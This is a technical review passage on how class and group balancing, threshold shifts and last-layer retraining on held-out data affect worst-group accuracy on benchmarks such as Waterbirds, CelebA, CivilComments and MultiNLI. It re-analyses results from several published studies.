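The effect on predictions is easiest to see for an ideal classifier, one whose outputs are the true class probabilities for the weighted data it was fitted to. Let $c$ stand for the core features and $a$ for the spurious attribute. Suppose that within each class the two are independent, so that among blond people, say, hair looks the same on men and women. Bayes' rule then splits the log-odds of class 1 over class 0 into three parts:

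$$\log\frac{p(1\mid c,a)}{p(0\mid c,a)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{p(1)}{p(0)}}_{\text{class prior}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p(c\mid 1)}{p(c\mid 0)}}_{\text{core features}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p(a\mid 1)}{p(a\mid 0)}}_{\text{spurious attribute}}$$

The classifier predicts class 1 when the sum is positive. Class balancing makes $p(1)$ and $p(0)$ equal, so the class-prior term becomes zero and the other two terms do not change. Group balancing also makes the attribute equally common in both classes, so only the core-feature term remains.

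For a blond man in CelebA, the class-prior term is $\log(24{,}267/138{,}503)=-1.74$. Men are 5.7% of the blond class and 48.3% of the non-blond class, so the spurious term is $\log(0.057/0.483)=-2.13$. Without balancing, the two terms sum to $-3.88$, so the evidence from his hair must favor "blond" by about 48 to 1 before the classifier labels him correctly. Class balancing removes the class-prior term, which lowers the required odds to about 8 to 1. Group balancing removes both terms, which lowers them to 1 to 1.

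The table below gives the same calculation for the groups that go against the usual association. A negative number puts the correct class at a disadvantage, and a positive number favors it.

| Dataset | Group | No balancing | Class-balanced | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird, land | −4.13 | −2.94 | 0 |
| | landbird, water | −1.75 | −2.94 | 0 |
| CelebA | blond, male | −3.88 | −2.13 | 0 |
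| | non-blond, female | +1.14 | −0.60 | 0 |
| CivilComments | toxic, no identity | −2.45 | −0.40 | 0 |
| | neutral, identity | +1.63 | −0.43 | 0 |
| MultiNLI | entailment, negation (against contradiction) | −1.99 | −2.00 | 0 |

In each of the two-class datasets, class balancing helps one of these groups and hurts the other. In Waterbirds, it hurts landbirds on water. The two numbers for a dataset have the same sum before and after class balancing, equal to minus the logarithm of the odds ratio: −5.88 for Waterbirds, −2.73 for CelebA and −0.83 for CivilComments. Class balancing changes how this total is split between the two groups, but only group balancing removes it. CivilComments does so well with class balancing because its total is small in magnitude.

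A toy calculation gives a feel for the size of these numbers. Suppose that the evidence from hair is normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, and that the class averages are three standard deviations apart. A handicap of $h$ then gives a group an accuracy of $\Phi(1.5-h/3)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Accuracy on blond men would be 58% without balancing, 78% with class balancing and 93% with group balancing. Accuracy on non-blond women would go from 97% to 90% to 93%. (The distance of three is a guess, so only the pattern matters.)

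The independence assumption is reasonable for Waterbirds, where the bird and the background come from different photographs. It is less safe for CelebA, and surely wrong for MultiNLI, since a word like "never" changes what a sentence means. Without the assumption, the class-prior and spurious terms still add up to the log ratio of two group shares, such as those of blond men and non-blond men, but the core term can also depend on the attribute. Group balancing still removes the disadvantage that comes from the shares, but it does not correct for core evidence that is weaker for one group than for another.

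### The rival explanation: a moved threshold

The class-prior term is the same for every example, so removing it shifts the log-odds by a constant. In a two-class problem, this is equivalent to moving the decision threshold. Suppose the true log-odds are a linear function of the last-layer features, $w\cdot e(x)+b$. Then the ideal class-balanced refit differs from the unbalanced one only in the offset $b$. Because the weights $w$ are the same, the classifier relies on the background, or on gender, as much as before.

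On this view, CB-LLR raises WGA only because it makes the classifier more likely to predict the rare class, which happens to contain the worst group. It does not make the last layer rely less on any feature.

Research on rare classes has studied this kind of correction for a long time. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, start from the balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of the separate classes. The best possible prediction by that measure is the class under which the input is most likely, $\arg\max_y p(x\mid y)$. Since $p(x\mid y)$ is proportional to $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$, one can train a network in the ordinary way and then subtract the log of each class's frequency from its score:

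$$\arg\max_y\; f_y(x)-\tau\log p(y)$$

With $\tau=1$, this removes the class-prior term exactly, provided the network's probabilities are accurate. Menon and colleagues point out that the technique has long been standard for samples in which a researcher has deliberately collected extra cases of a rare class.

Shifting the scores works well for a method with no retraining. It cut balanced error from 53.1% to 49.7% on ImageNet-LT, and from 38.7% to 34.0% on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Kang and colleagues gained five points on ImageNet-LT from a balanced refit of a slightly different network, so shifting the scores may give rare classes most of the benefit of a refit.

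Menon and colleagues also cast doubt on Kang and colleagues' explanation that the bias toward frequent classes comes from their longer weight vectors. They found this pattern in networks trained by gradient descent with momentum. With Adam, another common optimizer, the lengths were unrelated to class size or even shorter for more frequent classes, although the balanced error was comparable. The bias therefore does not depend on the lengths, and shifting the scores can correct it with either optimizer.

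Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) extended this work from classes to hidden groups in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation*. They conclude that very large networks don't have to be trained differently to do well on rare subgroups, and give two ways to lower the worst subgroup's error after training, which are to retrain the classification layer on the learned features or to change the decision threshold. The success of both methods is consistent with the idea that retraining the layer is partly a threshold change, though they claim the improvement only "in certain settings".

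The best evidence for the threshold explanation comes from Seo and Han's *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024). They multiply a trained network's score for each class by a constant, choosing the constants that give the best WGA on validation data. With two classes, this can only move the threshold. They apply it to ordinary networks and to networks trained throughout with balanced classes or groups. The table gives the WGA before and after scaling.

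| Training of the whole network | CelebA | CelebA, scaled | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5 | 82.8 | 76.3 | 81.6 |
| Class upweighting | 70.6 | 82.7 | 76.1 | 79.4 |
| Class subsetting | 65.7 | 80.8 | 72.8 | 75.9 |
| Group upweighting | 88.6 | 90.0 | 86.1 | 89.3 |
| Group subsetting | 87.8 | 88.3 | 86.5 | 87.1 |

On CelebA, moving the threshold of an ordinary network raises WGA by 48 points, more than class balancing does. When each network uses its best threshold, the class-balanced ones do no better than the ordinary one. Seo and Han conclude that class upweighting only selects one point on the ordinary network's existing trade-off between worst-group and average accuracy. The threshold that is best for the worst group lowers average accuracy from 95.5% to about 92%. The networks trained with balanced groups still lead by several points on both datasets,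 so group balancing does more than shift a common threshold.

The handicaps above predict this pattern. If a single shift can only divide a fixed total between two groups, the larger handicap must be at least half the total. For CelebA that minimum is 1.37, but class balancing leaves the larger handicap at 2.13. This would explain why Seo and Han could improve their class-balanced CelebA networks by another 12 to 15 points just by moving the threshold. For Waterbirds, class balancing already divides the total evenly, and further scaling of those networks gained only about three points.

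Getting past the minimum requires a separate threshold for each value of the attribute, which is what removing the spurious term amounts to. Seo and Han also tried this, training a small model to guess the attribute and then scaling the scores of, for example, men and women separately. Without changing the ordinary network, this brought its WGA to 88.5% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds, about the same as group DRO.

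Unlike CB-LLR, their method needs validation data with group labels to choose the constants, though not much of it. With 1% of the CelebA validation set, about 200 photographs, a single threshold still gave an average WGA of 79.2%, but the standard deviation between runs was 10 points. Class balancing needs no group labels because the class frequencies determine the size of the shift, but that size may not be the best one.

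### Where the two explanations agree and differ

For an ideal classifier, the two explanations describe the same change. The handicap of blond men is the log of the ratio of their share to that of non-blond men. Class balancing raises this ratio and, in the same step, moves the threshold. Both explanations therefore predict a large gain for blond men, a gain for toxic comments that brings them close to full group balance, and no change on MultiNLI. This means we can't use success on CelebA and CivilComments to tell which explanation is right.

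They disagree about whether the last layer relies less on the spurious attribute afterwards. If class balancing only moves the threshold, then:

- The weights of a class-balanced refit should point in the same direction as those of an unbalanced refit on the same data.
- Shifting the offset of the unbalanced refit by the log of the class ratio should reproduce the accuracy of CB-LLR on every group, not just the worst one.
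- The ranking of examples by score should not change. If the unbalanced refit scores a non-blond woman as blonder than a blond man, so should the balanced one, and no threshold can then get both right.

Seo and Han come close to running the second of these tests, but they balanced the training of whole networks rather than refitting a last layer. Hill and colleagues say it is an open question how a refit on better-balanced groups reweights core and spurious features.

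Another kind of test keeps the classes equal and varies only the within-class group ratio, as Hill and colleagues did in experiments described later. The class-prior term is then zero throughout, so correcting it can't cause any change in WGA. Such a test can show that group balance matters, but not that class balancing supplies it, because class balancing never changes the within-class ratio.

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) points out that the derivation of logit adjustment assumes $p(x\mid y)$ is the same in the training and test data. That assumption fails when the mix of hidden groups within a class changes. A classifier can have the lowest possible balanced error on data with CelebA's proportions and still misclassify most blond men, since they are only 6% of the blond class. Worst-group accuracy counts them as much as any other group, and correcting the class frequencies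 does not account for this difference in weight.

### Why a real last layer can depart from the ideal

In practice, a refit has finite data, imperfect features and usually a regularization penalty or a limited number of steps. Each can make class balancing do either more or less than move the decision threshold.

With few enough examples, the class weights may stop mattering. Half of the Waterbirds validation set is 600 images, and a ResNet-50 gives each image 2,048 features. With more features than images, a linear classifier can almost always fit every label. Menon and colleagues note that a solution with zero training loss is optimal whatever the example weights, so with enough training, balanced and unbalanced refits without a penalty would end up alike. In practice refits stop well before that, and Hill and colleagues found that theirs had still not converged after ten times the usual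 number of steps.

Inaccurate probabilities also cause error. Neural networks are often overconfident, which stretches their log-odds and makes a shift equal to the log of the class ratio too small. Menon and colleagues include the factor $\tau$ for this reason. On CIFAR-10-LT, a set of small images with artificially rare classes, the best value of $\tau$ lowered balanced error from 22.6% to 19.1%, but it made almost no difference on ImageNet-LT. A refit may avoid part of this problem because it learns its own offset from the data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates the class frequencies implied by a model's own predictions and corrects for those instead. Applying this correction after Kang and colleagues' balanced refit added 0.5 points on ImageNet-LT and 1.3 on iNaturalist, so the refit seems to have removed most, but not all, of the class bias.

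If the true log-odds are not linear in the features, the best linear fit depends on where the weight lies, and class balancing can then change how much the last layer relies on the attribute. It need not reduce it. Consider a last layer fitted to CelebA by squared error instead of the usual cross-entropy loss, with gender and hair independent within each class. Its weight on gender is proportional to

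$$\frac{p(\text{female}\mid\text{blond})-p(\text{female}\mid\text{not blond})}{\text{average variance of gender within a class}}$$

Class balancing leaves the numerator at 0.43, but it gives half of the total weight to the blond class, where gender varies much less because nearly everyone is a woman. This lowers the average within-class variance of gender from 0.22 to 0.15 and raises the last layer's weight on gender by 45% relative to its weight on hair. Group balancing makes both the numerator and the weight on gender zero. With cross-entropy, class balancing would not raise the relative weight on gender under the same assumptions. But real features may not satisfy those assumptions, and class balancing is not guaranteed to reduce the last layer's reliance on the shortcut.

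These departures also matter for the "free lunch" result. In its ideal form, neither explanation predicts this result, because the comparison network and the refit used the same class-balanced weights. The network may have fitted its training data so closely that the class weights had little effect until the last layer was refitted on examples the network had not memorized.

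## Does retraining on unseen data help by itself?

The "free lunch" refit had no advantage in group balance, but it used examples the network had never trained on. Hill and colleagues therefore started from the hypothesis that the unseen examples, not group balance, produced the gain. Their experiments led them to reject it.

### The neural-collapse hypothesis

Researchers have found *neural collapse* in networks trained well beyond the point where they classify every training example correctly. The features of all the examples in a class converge to nearly one point, the class mean. If 95% of a class belongs to one group, the class mean lies close to that group's features, so the mean for waterbirds would mostly reflect waterbirds on water. A last layer fitted to such means would favor the majority groups and make errors on new images of waterbirds on land.

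Earlier work had found that collapse happens on training data but not on held-out data. Hill and colleagues supposed that a refit on held-out examples, whose features are still spread out, would find a better boundary. They expected this because of a known tendency of gradient descent. If the classes are separable and there is no penalty on large weights, it moves toward the *maximum-margin classifier*, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. With classes labeled $+1$ and $-1$, that classifier solves

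$$\min_{w,b}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot e(x_i)+b)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

The distance from the boundary to the nearest examples is $1/\lVert w\rVert$, so the smallest weights give the widest margin.

Only the examples nearest the boundary affect the solution. Copying every landbird on land a hundred times would not move the boundary, so a group's size seems not to matter. If refitting found this solution, it could help small groups without any balancing.

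### When a wide margin helps small groups

A group's size can still matter indirectly, because a larger group is more likely to contain extreme examples. In *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is a problem. In their model, the four groups have the same round distribution, each centered at its own $y\mu + a\psi$. Here $y$ is the class, $a$ is the spurious attribute (both $+1$ or $-1$), $\mu$ is the core direction, and $\psi$ is the spurious direction, at right angles to $\mu$. Each majority group has $p$ examples and each minority group has $m$.

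Let $M(n)$ be the typical largest value among $n$ draws from the distribution, measured from its center along any one direction. As the samples grow, the result depends on the difference between $M(p)$ and $M(m)$:

- If $M(p)-M(m)$ exceeds $2\lVert\psi\rVert$ by a small allowance for chance, the maximum-margin classifier approaches the direction $\mu+\psi$. It uses the spurious feature exactly as if the minority groups did not exist.
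- If $M(p)-M(m)$ becomes negligible compared with $2\lVert\psi\rVert$, the classifier approaches the direction $\mu$. It ignores the spurious feature and has the best worst-group accuracy that a linear classifier can have.

We can picture the first condition by treating each group as a ball whose radius is the distance from the group's center to its most extreme examples. Within a class, the centers of the two balls are $2\lVert\psi\rVert$ apart. If the majority ball's radius exceeds the minority ball's by more than that, the minority ball lies entirely inside the majority ball, and no minority example is close enough to the boundary to affect it. If the radii are equal, the two groups constrain the boundary equally.

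So the result depends on the tails of the distribution. For a uniform distribution, $M(n)$ soon approaches a fixed limit, and unequal group sizes do no harm. For a Gaussian, it keeps growing, roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$. (The paper's abstract uses the phrase "heavy tails", but Gaussian tails, which statisticians usually call light, are enough.) With the Waterbirds counts of 1,057 and 56, the Gaussian formula gives $M(n)$ values of about 3.7 and 2.8 standard deviations. The minority would then have no influence if the two backgrounds were less than about 0.9 standard deviations apart, and some influence, though less than the majority, if they were further apart. The model also requires that a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly, so Gaussian classes must be moved further apart as the sample size grows.

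Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the group distributions in the last-layer features of a ResNet-50 did not look uniform. They then reduced the features to their four main components and fitted linear classifiers to them. Fitting on all the data gave a WGA of 66% on Waterbirds and 40% on CelebA, compared with 89% and 83% when fitting on group-balanced subsets.

This is weak support for the neural-collapse hypothesis. The "free lunch" refit used data as imbalanced within each class as the training set, and real features seem to have tails, so the theorem gives reason to expect a maximum-margin classifier to still neglect the small groups.

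### Do the features collapse?

Hill and colleagues measured collapse with a standard quantity called NC1, which compares the spread of features within classes to the spread between class means:

$$\mathrm{NC}_1=\frac{1}{K}\operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big)$$

$$\Sigma_W=\frac1n\sum_{i}(e_i-\mu_{y_i})(e_i-\mu_{y_i})^\top,\qquad \Sigma_B=\frac1K\sum_{y}(\mu_y-\bar\mu)(\mu_y-\bar\mu)^\top$$

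Here $e_i$ is the feature vector of example $i$, $\mu_y$ is the mean of class $y$, $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $K$ class means, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, a version of the matrix inverse that also exists for singular matrices. With two classes, the formula reduces to $2s^2/d^2$, where $d$ is the distance between the class means and $s^2$ is the within-class variance along the line joining the means. Full collapse means NC1 goes to zero.

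Storing the two matrices for a ResNet-50 would take 150 GiB, so they estimated the trace by averaging $z^\top\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}z$ over random vectors $z$. This average has the trace as its expected value, and computing it doesn't require the full matrices. This cut the memory to 2.3 MiB.

NC1 fell in the first few passes through the data and then stayed roughly level. It did not approach zero on any of the four benchmarks, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its value on the training data was also within a factor of ten of its value on held-out data, but the hypothesis requires a large difference. A Swin Transformer, a more recent type of image network, gave the same result on Waterbirds and CelebA.

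The estimates are noisier than Hill and colleagues suggest. Their argument that the relative error shrinks as the number of features grows assumes a matrix with many sizeable eigenvalues, but with two classes $\Sigma_B$ has rank one. Their variance formula then implies a standard error of at least 45% with the ten random vectors they used for images, and at least 82% with the three they used for CivilComments. Because the error is proportional to NC1, a fall to zero would still be visible, but the comparison between training and held-out data is rough.

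A more serious doubt is whether they measured the features the last layer uses. Their ResNet-50 vectors have 100,352 entries, 49 times the 2,048 that the last layer receives. That is the size of the network's output before averaging over a 7-by-7 grid of image positions. The BERT vectors are similarly long, apparently because they include every word position. Images of one class could differ from position to position and still have nearly identical averages, so the test does not quite rule out collapse in the features the last layer uses.

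### Does the refit find the widest margin?

The evidence didn't support the second half of the hypothesis either. Hill and colleagues correlated each group's test accuracy with its minimum margin, the smallest score by which the refitted layer correctly classified a held-out example from that group.

| Dataset | Range of correlations over the groups |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| CelebA | 0.46 to 0.53 |
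| CivilComments | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| MultiNLI | 0.21 to 0.50 |

They conclude that the margin does not predict accuracy. The CelebA correlations are not negligible, but like the others, they come from only three runs. The measure is also weak. It leaves out misclassified examples, so a group with many errors can still have a large minimum margin, and it is not adjusted for the overall size of the weights. A low correlation is therefore only mild evidence against the hypothesis.

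Their other test compared the direction of the refitted weights with that of the true maximum-margin solution. After ten times the usual number of steps, the two were still far apart. Theory predicts this slow convergence, because the bound on the error after $t$ steps shrinks only as $\log\log t/\log t$. Going from 1,000 steps to 10,000 lowers the bound by about 14%.

Hill and colleagues ran this test for ten times as many steps as their other refits, but with a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.01, so it amounts to roughly one normal refit. The test still answers the practical question, because a refit of normal length does not get close to the maximum-margin classifier. LaBonte and colleagues' refits would not reach that classifier even with unlimited training, because they penalized large weights.

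### Unseen data without balancing

A more direct test is whether unseen data improve WGA without any balancing. Hill and colleagues compared ordinary training on all the data with ordinary training on part of it followed by an unbalanced refit on the rest. On all four benchmarks, the refit either lowered WGA or left it within one standard deviation of training on all the data.

The earlier experiments of LaBonte and colleagues allow the same comparison. None of the rows below involves any balancing.

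| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the training set | 72.4 ± 1.0 | 44.1 ± 0.9 | 63.8 ± 6.2 | 67.4 ± 2.4 |
| ERM on training and held-out data | 81.6 ± 1.5 | 44.5 ± 3.4 | 59.1 ± 2.2 | 69.1 ± 1.3 |
| ERM on the training set, then a refit on held-out data | 87.5 ± 0.7 | 45.4 ± 2.3 | 54.7 ± 5.8 | 64.5 ± 0.8 |

The refit makes no difference on CelebA. WGA falls on CivilComments, though the runs vary too much to be sure, and falls more clearly on MultiNLI. WGA improves only on Waterbirds, because the validation images there are split evenly between backgrounds. When Hill and colleagues refit on a held-out part of the Waterbirds training set instead, the gain disappeared.

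The ideal classifier described earlier would behave the same way, because new examples with the same group shares leave blond men at the same disadvantage.

This is much better evidence against the hypothesis than the tests of its separate steps. If unseen data were enough, an unbalanced refit on it should have raised WGA regardless of what the features do during training, but WGA did not rise.

### Balancing without unseen data

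Class balance is not enough by itself either. LaBonte and colleagues also tried a class-balanced refit on the network's original training data. The table compares this refit with class-balanced training alone and with the held-out refits from the "free lunch" test.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced training, no refit | 72.6 ± 3.2 | 66.3 ± 3.2 | 60.2 ± 2.7 | 67.4 ± 2.4 |
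| CB-LLR on seen data | 71.0 ± 2.5 | 66.9 ± 1.4 | 61.9 ± 0.8 | 67.0 ± 1.5 |
| CB-LLR on held-out data, best of four splits | 77.4 ± 0.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 77.9 ± 1.5 | 63.0 ± 1.5 |
| CB-LLR on held-out data, 95/5 split | 72.4 ± 3.5 | 74.1 ± 2.1 | 80.7 ± 1.1 | 64.4 ± 1.1 |

Refitting on seen data changed WGA by less than two points on every dataset. On CivilComments, refitting on held-out data reached 77.9% WGA, compared with 61.9% for seen data, although both refits balanced the classes and drew on the same mix of groups. Choosing the best of four splits can't explain the gap, since the fixed split did even better. With the fixed split, held-out data was better by about seven points on CelebA and about one point on Waterbirds, where the advantage in the selected results was six points. On MultiNLI, held-out data did worse.

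The seen-data refit had ample data and training. On CivilComments, it had 20 times as many examples as the held-out refit. It made two passes through them instead of the usual ten for a held-out refit, but this was still about four times as much training.

Taken together, the results suggest that balance and unseen data depend on each other. Balancing the refit on seen CivilComments data gave 61.9%, an unbalanced refit on held-out data gave 57.6%, and a balanced refit on held-out data gave about 80%. The corresponding figures for CelebA are 66.9%, 41.9% and about 74%. (All of these start from a network trained with balanced classes. The unbalanced refits used validation data instead of a slice of the training set, but on these two datasets the group proportions are similar.)

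### Why seen examples might be less useful

One possible reason is that balancing has little effect when the network already fits its training data. With cross-entropy loss, an example's gradient on the last layer scales with its weight times $1-\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the probability given to the correct class. An example with $\hat p = 0.999$ has a factor of 0.001, while a misclassified one with $\hat p = 0.2$ has a factor of 0.8, 800 times as large. A class weight of 7.8, the class ratio on CivilComments, raises the first factor only to 0.0078.

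In *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023) observe that an ordinarily trained network can fit nearly all of its training set, including minority examples, yet do much worse on minority examples in held-out data. The held-out minority examples therefore have high loss and strongly influence last-layer retraining. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that memorized examples have low loss, so their gradients contain little useful information.

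Starting the refit from a fresh last layer complicates this argument, because a fresh layer has a high loss on every example at first. But if the network's features make the classes easy to separate on its training examples, the fresh layer will soon fit those examples too, and the class weights will lose most of their effect.

The CivilComments results fit this account. Class-balancing the training of the whole network did not clearly change WGA there (63.8% without it and 60.2% with it), as expected if the network had memorized its data. On CelebA, class-balancing raised WGA from 44.1% to 66.3%, so the weights did matter during training, and retraining on unseen data added less afterwards. Two datasets are too few to establish the pattern, though.

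Another possible explanation is that the features of seen minority examples are misleading. To illustrate this, we can take the toy classifier with a core feature $c$ and a spurious feature $s$, and add a third feature $r$ that equals $y$ for each minority example the network has memorized and zero for everything else. The score is now $w_c c + w_s s + w_r r$. On seen data, a refit can classify every example using only $s$ and a large enough $w_r$. On new data, $r$ is always zero, so this solution fails on the minority groups. A refit on held-out examples therefore has to use $c$ to classify those groups correctly.

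When Nguyen and colleagues plotted the features of seen and unseen Waterbirds images in two dimensions, the minority groups looked better separated from the majority groups in the unseen images. Such plots can distort distances, so this is only suggestive. The failure to find neural collapse is not evidence against this difference, because NC1 averages over all the training data. Waterbirds on land are only 1.2% of the images, so the network could memorize all 56 of them with little effect on NC1.

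They also compared seen and unseen data directly, using group labels and group DRO for the refit.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments (16 groups) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no refit | 69.8 | 44.4 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Refit on seen data | 75.2 | 69.2 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Refit on a held-out 30% | 89.6 | 90.6 | 68.6 | 77.9 |

Nguyen and colleagues found that, even with group labels, refitting on seen data scored 10 to 21 points lower than refitting on held-out data on three of the benchmarks. On CivilComments the difference was only one point, whereas LaBonte and colleagues found their largest gap there, 16 points. The two results are not directly comparable, because Nguyen and colleagues measured accuracy on the 16-group version and used only one of the eight identity categories in the refit. Still, the conflict is a reason not to treat the 16-point gap as typical.

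The decision threshold could also account for much of the gap on CivilComments. When a layer separates all of its training examples, many boundary positions fit them almost equally well, and the one training produces may be badly placed for new comments. Held-out comments from the two classes overlap, so the refit fits them best with a well-placed boundary. CivilComments has the weakest spurious association of the three datasets with unequal classes, so correcting the threshold might be nearly enough. One could test this by keeping the weights of the seen-data refit and using held-out comments only to set the offset. If WGA rose to about 80%, the unseen data would have helped by correcting the threshold, without changing how much the layer relied on any feature.

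## Does worst-group accuracy follow the group balance of the retraining data?

If better group balance in the retraining set explains the gains, changing that balance should change worst-group accuracy (WGA). LaBonte and colleagues tested this in 2023 by varying the worst group's share of the retraining set. Hill and colleagues later set the within-class group ratio in both the training and retraining data. Both teams kept the classes balanced.

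### Changing the amount of worst-group data

LaBonte and colleagues started from a small retraining set with equal groups, which on CelebA meant 92 photographs from each. They then replaced part of the worst group with examples from the other group in its class. When they kept 25% of the worst group, for instance, the CelebA set had 23 blond men, 161 blond women, and the same 92 non-blond men and 92 non-blond women. The total stayed at 368 photographs, with 184 in each class.

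They chose the worst groups by their accuracy under ordinary training (ERM). On Waterbirds they varied both groups with unusual backgrounds, and on MultiNLI they varied the entailment and "neither" pairs with a negation. The table gives the mean WGA over three runs.

| Worst-group data (% of balanced amount) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, no refit | 72.4 | 44.1 | 63.8 | 67.4 |
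| 2.5 | 53.5 | 61.1 | 75.3 | 67.3 |
| 5 | 53.5 | 62.8 | 75.4 | 67.4 |
| 12.5 | 63.1 | 72.0 | 75.5 | 67.6 |
| 25 | 73.6 | 78.2 | 75.5 | 67.8 |
| 37.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 67.8 |
| 50 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 67.9 |
| 75 | 86.5 | 87.0 | 76.1 | 68.0 |
| 100 | 90.4 | 88.7 | 76.1 | 68.3 |

On CelebA, going from two blond men to 23 adds 17 points, and the next 69 add only 10.5. LaBonte and colleagues found the size of the early increase surprising, but the ideal classifier described earlier would behave in much the same way. Let $p$ be the number of blond men as a fraction of the balanced amount. Men then make up $p/2$ of the blond class and half of the non-blond class, so the spurious term for a blond man is

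$$\log\frac{p/2}{1/2}=\log p$$

Each doubling of the number of blond men therefore removes the same amount of handicap, whether from 2 to 4 or from 46 to 92. The data fit this well. On a plot of WGA against $\log p$, a straight line from the first CelebA value to the last passes within about a point of all the others except the one at 5%, which is 3.5 points below the line.

Waterbirds has a similar curve, but its lower end is unreliable. By LaBonte and colleagues' rule, the balanced set has only about 33 images per group, so the lowest settings include at most one minority image. Retraining on such a set lowered WGA to 53.5%, 19 points below the network's WGA before retraining, even though the classes were equal in size. Class balance is not enough when a retraining set has almost no minority examples.

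The curves for the two text datasets are nearly flat. WGA changes by 0.8 points on CivilComments and 1.0 on MultiNLI, less than the standard deviations between runs (about five and two points, respectively). There are two problems with concluding from this that group balance doesn't matter for text.

In CivilComments, the group that LaBonte and colleagues varied, toxic comments that mention an identity, has the lowest accuracy but is the larger group in its class. Removing these comments makes an identity mention a sign that a comment is neutral, the reverse of the usual association. Unlike the CelebA curve, the CivilComments curve therefore doesn't run from the usual imbalance to balance.

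The text refits may also have been too short to pick up a shortcut. If LaBonte and colleagues used their standard settings, a refit on CivilComments took about 1,300 steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and fell to zero. Each weight could move by only about 0.007, less than the usual size of its random starting value. The MultiNLI results also suggest that the refits were too short. At the 5% setting, the small retraining set has a stronger link between negation and contradiction than the original data, yet WGA was 67.4%. In LaBonte and colleagues' main refits, which took many more steps, WGA was 64.7% with class balancing and 70.8% with group balancing. So group balance does matter on MultiNLI, at least in a longer refit.

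### The "67%" figure

LaBonte and colleagues summarize the experiment by writing that, on average, the first 25% of the worst-group data yields 67% of the increase in WGA over ERM. For each dataset, they calculate

$$\frac{\text{WGA}(p)-\text{WGA}_{\text{ERM}}}{\text{WGA}(1)-\text{WGA}_{\text{ERM}}}$$

where $p=1$ is the fully balanced set. On CelebA at 25%, this is $(78.2-44.1)/(88.7-44.1)$, or 76.5%. The other values at 25% are 6.7% on Waterbirds, 95.1% on CivilComments and 44.4% on MultiNLI. Their mean is 56%, not 67%. The mean at the 37.5% setting is 67%, so LaBonte and colleagues may have read the wrong row of their own table.

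Even the corrected mean is hard to interpret. The entire gain on MultiNLI is 0.9 points, so its 44.4% is a change of 0.4 points, well within the noise. The mean also includes gains that came from something other than the worst-group data. On CivilComments, 93.5% of the gain was already present at the 2.5% setting, with only about 13 toxic comments that mention an identity.

### Gains without more weight on the worst group

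The lowest settings are more informative than this average. On CelebA, the retraining set had two blond men, about 0.5% of its examples, while blond men were 0.9% of the training set, yet WGA rose from 44.1% to 61.1%. An unbalanced refit on held-out data, starting from the same kind of network, reached only 45.4%. On CivilComments, the share of toxic comments that mention an identity fell from 6.6% to about 0.6%, while WGA rose from 63.8% to 75.3%, although those runs varied more.

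This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of implicit group balancing, in which the worst group does better because it gets more weight. It fits the moved-threshold explanation better. A broader version could still be right, because the groups as a whole are closer to equal in this retraining set than in the CelebA training set. Equalizing them would require moving about 24% of the weight between groups, compared with 35% in the training set.

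The 12.5% setting nearly reproduces ordinary CB-LLR on CelebA, because its ratio of blond men to blond women, 0.07, is close to the natural 0.06. Its WGA of 72.0% is also close to the 71.1% that CB-LLR reached on the whole held-out set of 9,934 photographs, from the same kind of starting network. (A dozen blond men were apparently as useful as the 90 or so in the full set.)

On CelebA, the fully balanced refit has worst-group accuracy 44.6 points higher than ERM. Class-balanced last-layer retraining (CB-LLR) gains 27.9 of these points with almost no change in the within-class ratio, and balancing the groups within the blond class gains the other 16.7. An experiment that varies only the within-class ratio can therefore explain the 16.7 points, but not the 27.9 points gained by CB-LLR.

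### Setting the ratio in both stages

Hill and colleagues varied the within-class ratio more systematically. They set it to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0 in the training set and, independently, in the retraining set. They discarded data to reach each ratio, keeping the classes equal in size and the total amount of data in each stage constant. At a ratio of 1.0, the two groups in each class are equal in size, so retraining at that ratio is deep feature reweighting (DFR).

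The baseline for each retrained network was a network trained in the ordinary way on the data from both stages. On Waterbirds, for example, a network trained on 80% of the data, with its last layer retrained on the other 20%, was compared with one trained on all of it. Both networks used the same data, so extra data cannot explain any gain from retraining.

Retraining clearly beat ordinary training only when the retraining set had a higher group ratio than the training set. When its ratio was lower, retraining tended to do worse. Retraining at a given ratio also gave a WGA close to that of ordinary training at the same ratio, especially on CivilComments. Because Hill and colleagues set the ratios themselves, this is good evidence that group balance in the retraining data affects WGA and doesn't merely correlate with it.

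They repeated the experiment on Waterbirds and CelebA with Swin-Tiny, a transformer with about as many parameters as a ResNet-50, and found the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on the ResNet's convolutional design. However, the repeat used the same images and had the same shortage of minority examples as the original experiment.

That shortage is severe on Waterbirds, where a fifth of the training set contains about 11 waterbirds on land. A retraining set with four equal groups can therefore have at most about 44 images without repeats. If the total stays at 44, a ratio of 0.05 leaves about one minority image per class. The corresponding limits are about 364 photographs on CelebA and 4,200 comments on CivilComments, so the Waterbirds curves are the least reliable.

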